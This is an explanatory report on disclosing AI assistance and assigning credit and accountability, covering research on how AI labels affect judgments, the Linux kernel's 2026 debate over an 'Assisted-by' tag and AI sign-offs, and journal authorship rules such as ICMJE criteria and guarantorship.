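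In a crowdfunding experiment, *How to Disclose* (2026) found that potential backers thought less of a project's creator when AI had done more of the work, but thought more of the creator when the disclosure was explicit. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study in which readers of research abstracts speculated about where the text came from when they saw no disclosure. Disclosure ended the suspicion and raised their trust. They rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model as the clearest.

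*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not penalise papers whose authors disclosed AI assistance, but all of them penalised papers disclosed as entirely the work of AI.

### What AI users ought to get

These ratings don't establish what AI users deserve. The Microsoft engineers were wrong to rate identical code as less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior author's. But credit depends on how someone made the work as well as on the result. A reviewer who learns that a model wrote the code has good reason to give the person who used the model less credit for writing it, but not to think the code is worse.

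People sometimes judge a text separately from its creator. *LLM or Human* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which an AI label did not change readers' trust in the quality of a text, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. The judgement about effort may well be correct. The judgement about qualifications goes too far, because AI use removes some evidence of skill but doesn't show that skill is lacking, just as using a calculator doesn't show that an accountant can't add. Disclosing AI use also could not justify penalising women more than men for the same code.

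Less credit is often a fair exchange for convenience. A programmer who chooses to use a model and finishes work three hours early has little reason to complain. Workers have a stronger complaint when their employer requires them to use AI, sets a pace that rules out proper checking, keeps the savings and blames whoever's name is on the work. Watson held that a sanction is fair only if people have a reasonable opportunity to avoid it, and these workers have no such opportunity.

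### Giving reasons and making disclosure safe

In a September 2026 paper, Cao worries that AI users will take full responsibility for their work while sharing the credit with the system. Cao proposes tying authorship to a person who can give reasons for the work, defend it against challenges, and revise or withdraw it, regardless of how many prompts they wrote or how much they typed. Under this proposal, someone who leaves the execution to AI can still be the author if they make the judgements themselves.

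A user who likes a model's output may invent reasons for it afterwards and sincerely say that it was what they wanted all along. Cao therefore requires that the creator's reasons influenced the work while it was being made. Those reasons may change when the model produces something unexpected, as long as the creator considers the changes and can refuse the system's suggestions and set a new direction. An artist who can say only that something looks wrong may still qualify if that feeling consistently guides what they reject. A payroll programmer who says "I changed the rounding to the nearest penny because ten-pence steps underpaid people in my test" clearly qualifies.

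This is a test of credit as well as answerability because it requires that reasons shaped the work. An auditor who arrives after the program is finished may be able to explain and defend it without having made any of it.

Cao's test also casts doubt on the extra credit Robin received for using a personalised model. Robin's earlier writing may explain the new post's style, and Robin deserves credit for developing that style. But a system that predicts someone's past preferences can keep repeating them, and Robin only skimmed the result. If Robin had no reason for including any particular claim, using a personalised model hardly makes Robin the author of the useful advice.

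In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) is more concerned with people who understand and stand behind their work but lose credit as soon as they mention AI. Ye draws on interviews in Chinese newsrooms by Xiao and colleagues, who found that journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but were often reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless. When they don't disclose it, everyone sees only the finished articles, and the newsroom cannot work out which uses are acceptable or where an editor should look for errors.

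Ye makes three proposals. Disclosures should describe what the AI did, because polishing a sentence is very different from recommending a decision. Institutions should name the judgements that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct, such as how a news story frames the facts. People should be able to disclose AI use without an automatic penalty, and there should be a procedure for challenging and repairing the work if something is wrong.

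Respondents to a survey reported in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would probably welcome the first of these. They often feared that a bare AI label would erase their contribution, and those open to disclosure generally preferred to describe how they had used the tool.

Ye's position paper does not test whether its proposals would make people more honest. The proposals could also be taken too far. If disclosure never affected credit, someone who skimmed a model's output would get the same recognition as someone who wrote the piece, and the disclosure would do little to help anyone assess their skill. Ye objects only to people losing credit automatically, so credit could still depend on what the person did. At the payroll firm, a programmer could write that a model produced the routine and that the programmer specified the rounding rule and checked the results against last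 year's payslips. A manager who reads that note can give credit for the rule and the checks, and knows whom to ask if a payslip is £10 short.

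## The Linux kernel's rules for AI-assisted code

Disclosing that a model wrote part of a program helps a manager decide what to credit and what to check. The developers of the Linux kernel spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to require such disclosure. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and controls memory, files and hardware on most web servers and every Android phone. Developers email patches (proposed edits to the code) to the maintainers responsible for each part of the kernel, and accepted patches enter a permanent public history. In April the project began asking for a label on AI-assisted patches. By November it had dropped the label but kept a much older rule that a person must sign every patch.

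### What a sign-off certifies

The signature is a line of text, "Signed-off-by", followed by the person's name and email address. Anyone who adds it agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement introduced in 2004 by Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say over the kernel. A year earlier, the software company SCO had sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux, and the project had no orderly record of where its code came from.

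The signer certifies one of three things about the patch: that they created at least part of it and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence; that it builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable licence; or that somebody who certified it passed it to them and they have not changed it. The signer also accepts that the record, including their name, will stay public indefinitely.

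An engineer who fixes a kernel bug in working hours may need the employer's permission to sign off on it, because the employer probably owns the copyright. The maintainer who accepts the fix adds another sign-off before sending it on towards Torvalds. According to the kernel guidelines reproduced in *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), the sign-offs should show the real route a patch took, and the first one indicates who mainly wrote it. Sign-offs therefore serve partly to credit the author.

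Contributors who sign the certificate don't promise that their code works. They can truthfully certify an original patch full of bugs, and the GPL's warranty disclaimer covers them if it does damage. Accountability for bugs comes from the project's customs instead. Maintainers expect whoever sent a patch to answer questions about it and help fix it, and they can refuse that person's later work. In 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, stopped accepting patches from the University of Minnesota after researchers there deliberately submitted flawed ones to see whether reviewers would notice.

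The AI rules put some of this custom into writing. The Linux kernel project's *AI Coding Assistants*, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, forbids AI agents to add a sign-off because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Someone who signs AI-written code therefore vouches for more than the certificate covers.

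### How the tag came and went

Kernel developers had been discussing a label since July 2025. *[RFC PATCH] docs* proposed a "Generated-by" line naming the tool, with the prompt included where possible so that others could learn from it. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that Konstantin Ryabitsev wanted the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Torvalds also doubted that the project needed a special tag, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). But the maintainers agreed at their 2025 summit that contributors should disclose their use of AI, and Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, wrote the rules.

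The April version asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and the exact model, and gave "Claude:claude-3-opus" as an example. Contributors could also list specialised analysis programs, but not basic tools such as compilers and text editors. The tag's stated purpose was to track AI's changing role in kernel development.

On 1 July Christian Brauner, a maintainer of the kernel's file-system code, proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", for large language model. Brauner's explanation, which Corbet (2026) reposted in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, was that naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little or no useful information to maintainers. The next day Jeff Layton proposed abolishing the tag. In the discussion that followed, *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), Layton also complained about the advertising, and said that not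 everyone followed the rule and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information.

Kroah-Hartman objected. "We want to know if a LLM is being used," he replied, adding that the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. He told Layton that contributors could make up a name for the model as long as they disclosed that they had used one.

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, took up Brauner's milder change on 22 July. He was nervous about applying it without a consensus, and said at least one maintainer was deleting the tags from patches before accepting them. By September, the Linux kernel project's rules asked only for "Assisted-by: LLM".

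About 30 kernel developers agreed to drop the tag at the 2026 summit in Prague on 8 October, and Levin posted a patch the next day to remove it from the rules. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported on 16 October that Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal and that the project had not yet merged Levin's patch. The Linux kernel project's documentation of 5 November no longer has the tag, but it keeps the April wording of the ban on AI sign-offs and the human submitter's four duties.

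### Why maintainers gave up on it

The tag had become a poor guide to who was using AI. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release, or about 10%, carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed at the summit that roughly 90% of contributors used language models.

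Airlie's guess is about how many people use AI, not how many patches, but even a much lower rate of use would have made a missing tag nearly meaningless. If contributors had AI help with 70 of every 100 patches and tagged ten of those, 60 of the 90 untagged patches would still be AI-assisted. A reviewer who took a missing tag to mean human-written code would be wrong two times out of three.

Some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew it but didn't disclose their use of AI. In July a developer pointed out that maintainers could not enforce it, because a contributor could deny using a model and nobody could prove otherwise. Corbet thought the project should either seriously enforce the rule or drop it. At the time, about 5% of the changes in the first test release of Linux 7.2 had the tag, and the share had roughly doubled by October. The increase may mean that more people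 were complying, or only that more were using AI.

Torvalds told the summit that many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and worried that a compulsory tag might put them off the tools. The shame has some basis, since engineers in the experiment by Acar and colleagues rated peers who used AI as less competent. Some wanted to drop the tag, but Shuah Khan still found it useful, and Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said that such a tag would help in deciding whom to spend time on, which makes sense if contributors might otherwise paste a maintainer's explanation straight into a chatbot.

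When the debate moved to the mailing list, Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed to state what it expected of people using AI, even if some would ignore it. On 13 October Torvalds replied that Pinchart should give up compilers and write in assembler, the low-level language that a compiler produces. In the same reply, which Linuxiac quotes, Torvalds refused to make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs. He expected contributors to understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used.

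But Pinchart had asked for disclosure, and the reply was mostly about bans. The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it sounds. A compiler translates what a programmer wrote and, apart from rare bugs, keeps its meaning, whereas a model makes choices the programmer may never have considered, such as what to do when two processors change the same data at once. Reviewers therefore have a reason to ask about the model that they don't have for the compiler.

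Torvalds makes a stronger case about understanding. Whether contributors can answer for a patch depends on whether they understand it, not on whether they wrote it by hand or generated it. But reviewers have difficulty judging that understanding by email, because a contributor can feed a reviewer's questions to a model and paste back the answers.

### What reviewers still want to know

Maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", according to LWN's summit report, which is quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They agreed that the permanent history need not record AI use, and suggested putting this information in the cover letter, as Ryabitsev had wanted in 2025.

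A reviewer needs the information before accepting a patch. In July one maintainer said they used it to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, and needed it only in some readable form when the patch arrived. The kernel's separate guidance on generated content, which the October decision did not change, lets maintainers ask for more testing, review the patch later or reject it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*.

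In a cover letter, a contributor can also explain that a model drafted the tests but a person designed the fix, or that nobody has run the code on real hardware. Ryabitsev had tried to fit some of this detail into the tag with a few words in brackets, such as "design, codegen, tests". But with one-word labels, contributors still have to decide how much help counts. In the July discussion, a developer asked where the line fell between having a model write a whole patch from one request and carefully reviewing everything it wrote. Fedora, a Linux distribution, requires disclosure when a "significant part" of a contribution comes from AI, LWN reported in October 2025. Contributors will draw that line in different places, but they don't need to draw it if they describe what the model did.

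AI use disclosed only in a cover letter is hard to search for later. Supporters of the tag pointed out that a standard line is quick to spot and that a computer can list every patch containing it. Cover letters stay in the public mailing-list archives, but someone would have to read each one to find the AI-assisted patches. Contributors who ignored a one-line tag may not write a paragraph either.

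The current rules also require evidence that a reviewer can check. An AI assistant that looks for bugs must try to write a test that triggers any non-trivial bug it finds, then write a fix and verify it. A test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards is more useful to a reviewer than the name of the model. The assistant must also state plainly what it could not build or test, and leave a person to send the report. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

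Models now also do some of the reviewing. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and an effort that runs several advanced models on each patch to filter out made-up faults. If a model also wrote the patch, the person who signs it may be the first human to read it closely, so the duty to review generated code matters more than it did when all reviewers were human.

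### Credit for the model and for the person

The April rules put the tag under the heading "Attribution", which suggests credit, and Brauner and Layton objected to the tag partly because it publicised AI companies. The change to "LLM" settled that complaint because a generic label gives nobody recognition. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, has separated credit from disclosure more deliberately. According to an LWN summary that a developer quoted on the kernel list, Kubernetes contributors must disclose AI assistance but may not list an AI tool as co-author or add an "assisted-by" line.

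Christoph Hellwig, another long-standing kernel developer, argued that attribution is only worth having for tools like Coccinelle, which uses a script to make the same edit in many places. People paste the script into the description of the change, where others can read it and run it again. Naming a model doesn't let others reproduce the change, because the same request may produce different code the next time.

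Leaving the model out of a patch's credits can mislead people about the programmer's skill, though it doesn't wrong the model. Employers treat a programmer's kernel patches as evidence of skill, and the first sign-off looks the same whether the programmer worked out a difficult fix or approved one that a model wrote.

Torvalds was open about using AI himself. In October he published patches that reduced the extra work the kernel does when many threads (parts of a program running at the same time) read the same file. His development branch credited Anthropic's Claude Code, as Rudra (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*. By Torvalds' account, summarised in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), the assistant wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. He ran the speed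 tests himself and measured a 23-fold improvement on an artificial benchmark, but warned that no real workload would gain that much.

Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a particular order, and raised concerns about how the patches freed memory. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before. Torvalds deserves credit for choosing the problem and directing the solution, but much less for writing the code. The episode shows the limits of his standard, because even someone who knows the kernel as well as he does can miss a fault in code they directed. People write race conditions by hand too, which is why the kernel relies on review as well as on the author's understanding.

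### Tracing faults after the tag

LPAR, a blog that strongly opposes the October decision, argues that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will be able to tell whether generated code caused the defects. The commit history partly addresses this objection because it still shows which patch introduced a fault and who signed it, so developers can question that person and undo the change.

It is not enough to answer wider questions, such as whether AI-assisted patches cause more bugs than others. The tag would not have been a reliable way to answer that question either, because the contributors who used it were probably more careful than those who didn't, and many patches without it were also AI-assisted.

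The change to "LLM" caused a more practical loss, because developers could no longer search for patches by model version. Suppose engineers discover that one version of a model often writes code that fails to release a lock, which can freeze a computer. Under the April rules, they could have searched for patches that named that version and checked those first. Removing the generic tag in October took away much less, since it didn't identify the version. A project that wanted to keep this ability could record the model's version somewhere searchable but inconspicuous, which would also limit the advertising, though it would still depend on contributors telling the truth.

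### Whether hidden AI code weakens the GPL

LPAR also warns that companies will be able to distribute modified versions of the Linux kernel without sharing the source code, as the GPL requires them to do. The GPL relies on copyright, which in the United States protects only the human-written parts of a work. LPAR argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel are AI-generated, nobody will be able to claim US copyright in it, and the GPL will be unenforceable.

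Records of who wrote the code matter in court. In 2016 a court in Hamburg dismissed Hellwig's GPL case against the software company VMware because he had not shown precisely enough which of his protected code VMware was using. If some of the code came from AI and this was not disclosed, a company in VMware's position could also dispute who wrote it.

But LPAR's conclusion goes too far. People wrote millions of lines of the kernel before language models could program, and a company can't ship a working kernel without those lines. Adding generated code to a file doesn't cancel the copyright in the human-written code around it. The tag would have been weak evidence anyway, since it never showed which lines a model had written and most patches lacked it. A developer who went to court could instead use drafts, emails and saved conversations with the model as evidence. The risk will grow as generated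 code replaces older code, so developers who may want to enforce the GPL have good reason to keep such records now.

The certificate raises a different copyright problem because signers vouch for their right to submit code whose origins they may be unable to discover. *Concerns about AI code in the kernel*, a message sent to the mailing list in May 2026, cites cases where models had reproduced substantial pieces of others' code without the user's knowledge. The message describes this as a moral problem for free software as well as a legal one. With an "Assisted-by" tag, reviewers would at least have known to look for copying. But signers can't inspect what the model learned from, so if they made a reasonable search for matches before signing, it would be harsh to treat the signature as a lie because a match turns up later.

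### Projects with other rules

Posch writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. Open Source Says No, an online catalogue that relies partly on readers to suggest entries, listed 22 projects with outright bans in November 2026.

Servo, a browser engine that other programs can embed, forbids any content generated by language models or "other probabilistic tools". QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, uses the same Developer Certificate of Origin as the kernel but, unlike the kernel, declines AI-generated contributions. Its maintainers do not think a contributor can credibly certify the right to submit a model's output, because the legal status of that output is unsettled.

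A ban on AI-assisted code spares reviewers from working out how much a contributor understands, and gives them a simple reason to reject large numbers of poor patches. But it is no easier to enforce than the kernel's tag requirement, since someone willing to leave out a one-line tag would probably break a ban too. A careful programmer who would have disclosed using AI has to work without it or contribute elsewhere.

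*Human Responsible* (2026), from the website AI Contribution Policies, is a template that any project can adopt. Projects that use it promise not to ask what tools contributors use on their own machines, but contributors must test their code and be able to explain it line by line. They must also leave out any note about AI, and maintainers may automatically close submissions that contain one. The stated reason for this rule is the correct point that disclosure "does not make an unacceptable contribution acceptable".

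| | May contributors submit AI-written code? | Do they tell reviewers about AI use? | Does the permanent record name the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, from October 2026 | Yes, if a person reviews and signs it | Maintainers want to know, preferably in the cover letter | Not required |
| Kubernetes | Yes, with AI as an aid | Required | Tags crediting AI forbidden |
| Servo | No | The ban leaves nothing to disclose | No |
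| "Human Responsible" template | No, though private use of tools is allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The template is stricter about tools than its promise suggests. Contributors must affirm that they wrote the submission themselves, and maintainers may reject it if they merely suspect that AI generated it. A programmer who had a model write a fix, then tested it and understood every line, could take responsibility for it as well as anyone but could not truthfully affirm having written it. A programmer who used a model only to find the bug and wrote the fix by hand could truthfully affirm this, but would risk rejection by mentioning the model. If the programmer therefore didn't mention it, the reviewer would lose a useful warning to check whether the bug is real.

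## Authorship of scientific papers written with AI

The Linux kernel's sign-off shows who vouches for a patch, but less reliably who wrote it. Scientific journals use one list of names, the byline, for both purposes. Authorship earns researchers credit towards jobs, promotions and grants, and makes them answerable if the paper turns out to be wrong. *What's the point of authors?* lists credit and accountability as separate roles of authorship, alongside giving the paper a speaker, helping readers judge its credibility, and creating a marketplace for ideas. Large research teams made it hard for the same people to fill all these roles long before researchers used ChatGPT to draft papers.

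### How journals join credit to accountability

The most influential authorship rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
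2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved.

The first two criteria mainly concern credit and the last two accountability. Anyone who meets only some of the criteria belongs in the acknowledgements. Everyone who meets the first criterion should get a chance to meet the rest, so a team leader can't exclude a colleague by never showing them the draft.

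Suppose an economist designs a study of payroll errors, a fieldworker collects 10,000 payslips, and a statistician analyses them. They report that employers underpaid 400 people, or 4%. But the statistician's code wrongly included 150 people whose employers had already made up the shortfall, so the true figure is 2.5%. If all three worked on the text and approved it, they are all authors, and each must make sure that somebody investigates the mistake. A colleague who only raised the money or corrected the English is thanked in the acknowledgements and isn't accountable for the mistake.

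Some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author in the winter of 2022–23. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the dispute that followed, in which some people argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough, and others that researchers should not use AI to prepare papers at all. Most journals settled on a middle position, allowing researchers to use AI if they disclose it but not to list it as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) reasons that a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) gives much the same reason, and adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

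ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance in January with a new section on AI, which has separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. Authors must describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, while AI used to collect or analyse data goes in the methods. ICMJE also added a section saying that all authors should be able to review the data behind a study (ICMJE annotated changes, 2026). When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data.

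*AI and authorship*, a journal policy from September 2026, makes human authors "solely accountable" for everything they submit, including code and analysis that AI produced. If the economist and the fieldworker had used a model instead of the statistician, they would have to answer for the wrong percentage themselves, even if neither knew much about statistics.

### Ghosts and guests

Bylines often break these rules. They may leave out someone who did enough work to qualify (a ghost author) or include someone who didn't (a guest author).

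Guest and ghost authorship often occur together. In 2008, researchers who had studied internal documents from lawsuits over Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, reported that company employees and hired writers had prepared papers and then recruited academics as authors. One draft listed its lead author as "External author?". Merck replied that the academics had made real contributions. A guest who has not contributed receives credit for somebody else's work and can't answer detailed questions about it. The ghost could answer them, but readers don't know whom to ask, or that the ghost's employer sells the drug.

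The ICMJE has researchers, rather than the journal's editor, decide who qualifies as an author, and its first criterion, "substantial contributions", gives them a lot of discretion. *And the credit goes to …*, a study of ghost and guest authorship in the social sciences, attributes a wide gap between deserved and actual credit to the vagueness of that phrase.

### Contributors and guarantors

In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed separating the two functions of a byline, credit and accountability. In "When authorship fails", published in the medical journal JAMA, they suggested replacing authors with contributors and stating in each paper what each contributor did. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who had done a substantial part of the work, had made an extra effort to check the integrity of the whole project, and were ready to answer for it.

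In the payroll study, the economist might be the guarantor. The statistician would get credit for the analysis, but the economist would have to ask before publication how the code treated payslips that employers had corrected. This resembles commercial outsourcing, except that a guarantor, unlike a paying client, must have helped to do the work.

Many journals adopted the first half of the proposal but kept the word "author". They ask for a statement of who did what, often using CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy. Its 14 roles include conceptualisation, software, formal analysis, raising funds and writing the original draft. None of the roles involves answering for the whole paper. A person can also fill a role without qualifying as an author, since ICMJE doesn't accept raising funds as sufficient for authorship. ICMJE welcomes contribution statements but points out that they leave open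 how much work, and of what quality, makes someone an author.

### Levy's argument from human co-authors

COPE's position depends on the claim that authors can take responsibility for their papers. Levy (2024) argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that many authors can't.

Levy takes COPE to mean that authors must be answerable for their papers, and agrees that AI systems can't be. But a doctor who runs one site of an international trial may be unable to comment usefully on the rest. Hurshman and colleagues mention a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination with more than 15,000 co-authors. In some projects nobody, including the lead author, understands every part well enough to vouch for the whole. Some sciences also rely on computer models that have developed over many years in ways nobody can now reconstruct.

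If journals accept these people as authors, it is arbitrary to exclude an AI system because it can't answer for the whole paper. Levy sees three ways out:

- **Drop accountability.** Anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution is an author. Journals might then have to accept that some AI systems already qualify.
- **Enforce it strictly.** Only people who can vouch for the whole paper are authors, and the others get a lesser status, which Levy calls "authorship-lite". Many important papers would have no authors.
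- **Make it local.** Each author answers only for their own contribution. Most current human authors would still qualify, but AI systems would not, because they can't take responsibility even for their own part.

Levy doesn't choose between them, but says that the third would require the least change. His article ends with the standard declaration that he is "solely responsible for the overall content as guarantor". A sole author can easily promise this for a three-page philosophy paper, but it is much harder to promise for a trial with hundreds of authors.

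### Helgesson and Bülow's reply

Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that Levy's third option is what the ICMJE criterion means. As Pär Segerdahl summarises their argument on The Ethics Blog, nobody can be responsible for parts of a study that they have neither the knowledge nor the competence to judge. But an author who suspects a problem in somebody else's part must raise it and, unless they can quickly rule it out, make sure that somebody investigates. This duty begins while the research is under way.

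A retraction in 2020 shows how such a duty can work. That May, The Lancet published a study reporting that COVID-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. The data, supposedly from 96,000 patients, came from a small company called Surgisphere, whose chief executive was one of the four authors. When outside researchers questioned the figures, the other three authors couldn't defend them, but they did get the doubts investigated by asking for an independent review. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, and the three retracted the paper within two weeks of publication. They would have done better to look at the data before publishing, as ICMJE's new rule on access to data expects.

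Levy had already considered the view that accountability only means being able to arrange checks, and rejected it as too undemanding. He argues that a research coordinator who took no part in the study could meet that condition. This objection is weak, because authors must meet all four criteria and the coordinator would fail the first.

The ICMJE's wording supports both sides. The committee expects authors to know which colleagues are responsible for which parts, and this would be pointless if every author could answer for the whole paper. But it also says members of a large group should have "full confidence" in the accuracy of each other's work, which few people could honestly claim about hundreds of colleagues.

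Levy shows that being unable to answer for the whole paper is a poor reason for excluding AI. Helgesson and Bülow identify a better reason, which is that an AI system, unlike a human co-author, can't have a duty to raise doubts and help resolve them. But their account works less well when an AI system does part of the research, because nobody then has local responsibility for that part. The table shows who would have to answer for the wrong percentage in the payroll study.

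| Rule | If the statistician made the error | If an AI system made it |
|---|---|---|
| Each author must be able to answer for the whole paper | Perhaps nobody qualifies as an author | Perhaps nobody qualifies as an author |
| Each author answers only for their own part | The statistician | Nobody, unless an author takes on the analysis |
| Each author must also get doubts investigated | All three, with the statistician explaining the code | The economist and the fieldworker, perhaps with outside help |
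| A guarantor answers for the whole paper | The economist | The economist |

### What an AI system lacks

An AI system can do some of what people expect of an accountable author. Bioethics Today's *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* accepts that an AI system may be able to explain how an article came about, but holds that it lacks moral responsibility. An AI system could rerun the payroll analysis and find the 150 wrongly included people, perhaps faster than the statistician could. But it has no obligation to anyone to do so, and no career to lose if it hides the mistake.

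Segerdahl doubts that ChatGPT can make an intellectual contribution at all, because contributing to research involves judging whether objections to one's own ideas are sound. This doubt is harder to defend now that models find and repair errors in their own proofs.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) consider systems that can plan and carry out much of a study themselves. They say such an agent can cause a result, as a three-year-old can break a plate in a shop, but is not a moral agent, because it neither understands its duties nor has its own motive to fulfil them. It therefore can't be an author or validly consent to publication. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires and that future systems might have it. Journals can exclude current systems without settling that debate, since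 they have no way to hold a system to an obligation.

Resnik and colleagues also reply to Levy that somebody must be responsible if a result can't be reproduced or an image looks fabricated, especially when a mistake could endanger patients. This is a strong argument for requiring at least one accountable person per paper, but a guarantor would meet that requirement without everyone on the byline having to be accountable.

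### Directing an AI as a senior author

Another dispute is whether a person counts as an author of a paper that AI wrote for them. Hurshman and colleagues compare two imaginary professors. Smith gives a junior researcher a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. She criticises the researcher's draft, checks the revised version, and adds her name as senior author. Jones does the same with a language model and discloses its use. Smith meets all four ICMJE criteria without writing a word, so Jones must meet them too. Anyone who denies that Jones is an author would also have to deny that Smith and many senior researchers are authors.

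The comparison doesn't help people who skim a model's draft and submit it, because they haven't reviewed it critically. Even a careful user like Jones has to do more than Smith, whose Charlie is a junior researcher who can answer for the parts he wrote. Jones's Charlie is a language model and can't do that, so she may have to vouch for everything. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that her contribution may in some sense be more authorial than Smith's.

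Senior authors don't always check the work they put their names to. Gerald Schatten of the University of Pittsburgh was the senior author of a 2005 paper in Science that claimed to have derived stem cells from cloned human embryos. His South Korean collaborators had fabricated the data. A university panel found that Schatten took no part in the fabrication, but criticised him for failing to check the work while benefiting from being listed as an author. A journal that accepts Jones as an author should expect her to check the work more carefully than Schatten did.

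*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) proposes that contributors have done enough only if they retain "authorial warrant" for their claims, meaning that they can understand, justify and defend them. The practical test is whether they can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim. Controlling the design and approving the final text are not enough. Contributors need this warrant only for their own claims, which fits Levy's third option.

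If a model had analysed the payslips, the economist would pass this test by explaining why the study should leave out people whose employers had already paid them back. She could learn this by studying the code afterwards. She could then answer for the analysis, but would still deserve little credit for devising it.

*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a case study in which an AI agent did most of the implementation and debugging of scientific software under a physicist's supervision. The physicist spent much less time on it but redesigned the software's architecture, rejected a misleading calibration fix, and identified the correct formula for one calculation. The paper argues that credit should depend on how irreplaceable a contribution was, not on its volume. Any capable coding agent could have fixed the routine bugs, but none of the agents in the study could have made the physicist's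 three interventions.

Irreplaceability is a better measure of credit than hours or lines of code, but it changes as AI improves. If next year's agents can find the right formula unaided, a physicist who supplies it then will deserve less credit than the physicist in the case study, who found it when the available agents couldn't. The project published a log of the supervision alongside the code, so readers can check who made the important decisions.

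### A guarantor at submission

In 2026 Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and two colleagues invited commentaries on authorship in "Death, authorship and generative AI", published in JME Practical Bioethics. Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal Bioethics for 25 years, replied with "Why journal editors should stop policing authorship". By his account, they think AI will force people to separate the functions of authorship, and different kinds of work may need different criteria. Papers may also appear for which neither the person nor the machine meets the traditional criteria.

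Schuklenk calls AI authorship a pseudo-problem. Some people now send the journal two or three article-length manuscripts a week, and editors cannot reliably tell who wrote them. AI detectors are easy to fool and often flag the prose of non-native English speakers as machine-written. Reviewers can still judge whether an argument is sound, and many journals already hide authors' names from them. Schuklenk therefore wants journals to require a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they aren't. In Schuklenk's view, accountability comes with submitting a paper, whoever or whatever wrote it, and universities and funders can work out who deserves credit.

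Schuklenk cites Rennie as a forerunner, but Rennie, Yank and Emanuel wanted a guarantor who had contributed substantially to the research. Schuklenk would accept someone who had reviewed, fact-checked and approved a manuscript that a model largely wrote. That may be enough for a philosophical argument, since everything a reader needs to assess it is on the page. It is less convincing for the payroll study, because a guarantor who reads only the finished manuscript can't see which payslips the code included.

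Hiring committees know even less than journals do about how applicants produced their papers. If journals stop asking about contributions and leave credit to universities, these committees will have to rely mostly on applicants' own accounts. Someone who submits three manuscripts a week could build an impressive publication list long before anyone found the errors in the papers.

A stricter approach would require researchers to submit all their prompts and the model's replies with each manuscript. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (Earp, Schuklenk and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case that led one scholar to propose this. An academic had published many articles on seemingly unrelated topics, with a note that ChatGPT "partially generated" the text and the author edited it. Readers can't tell from such a note whether the model wrote 1% of an article or nearly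 all of it.

Earp and colleagues reply that the rule would mainly burden honest people. Someone willing to claim authorship of a paper they barely worked on could hide the AI use or falsify the record, while a careful researcher who consulted several models might have to assemble hundreds of pages of transcripts. An expert on Egyptian archaeology has no particular skill in reading them. Researchers might also avoid asking a model basic questions or testing unpopular ideas if they knew reviewers would see the conversation. Disclosure is already rare. Of more than 1,000 papers that 20 bioethics journals published in 2024, only 12 mentioned whether the authors had used AI.

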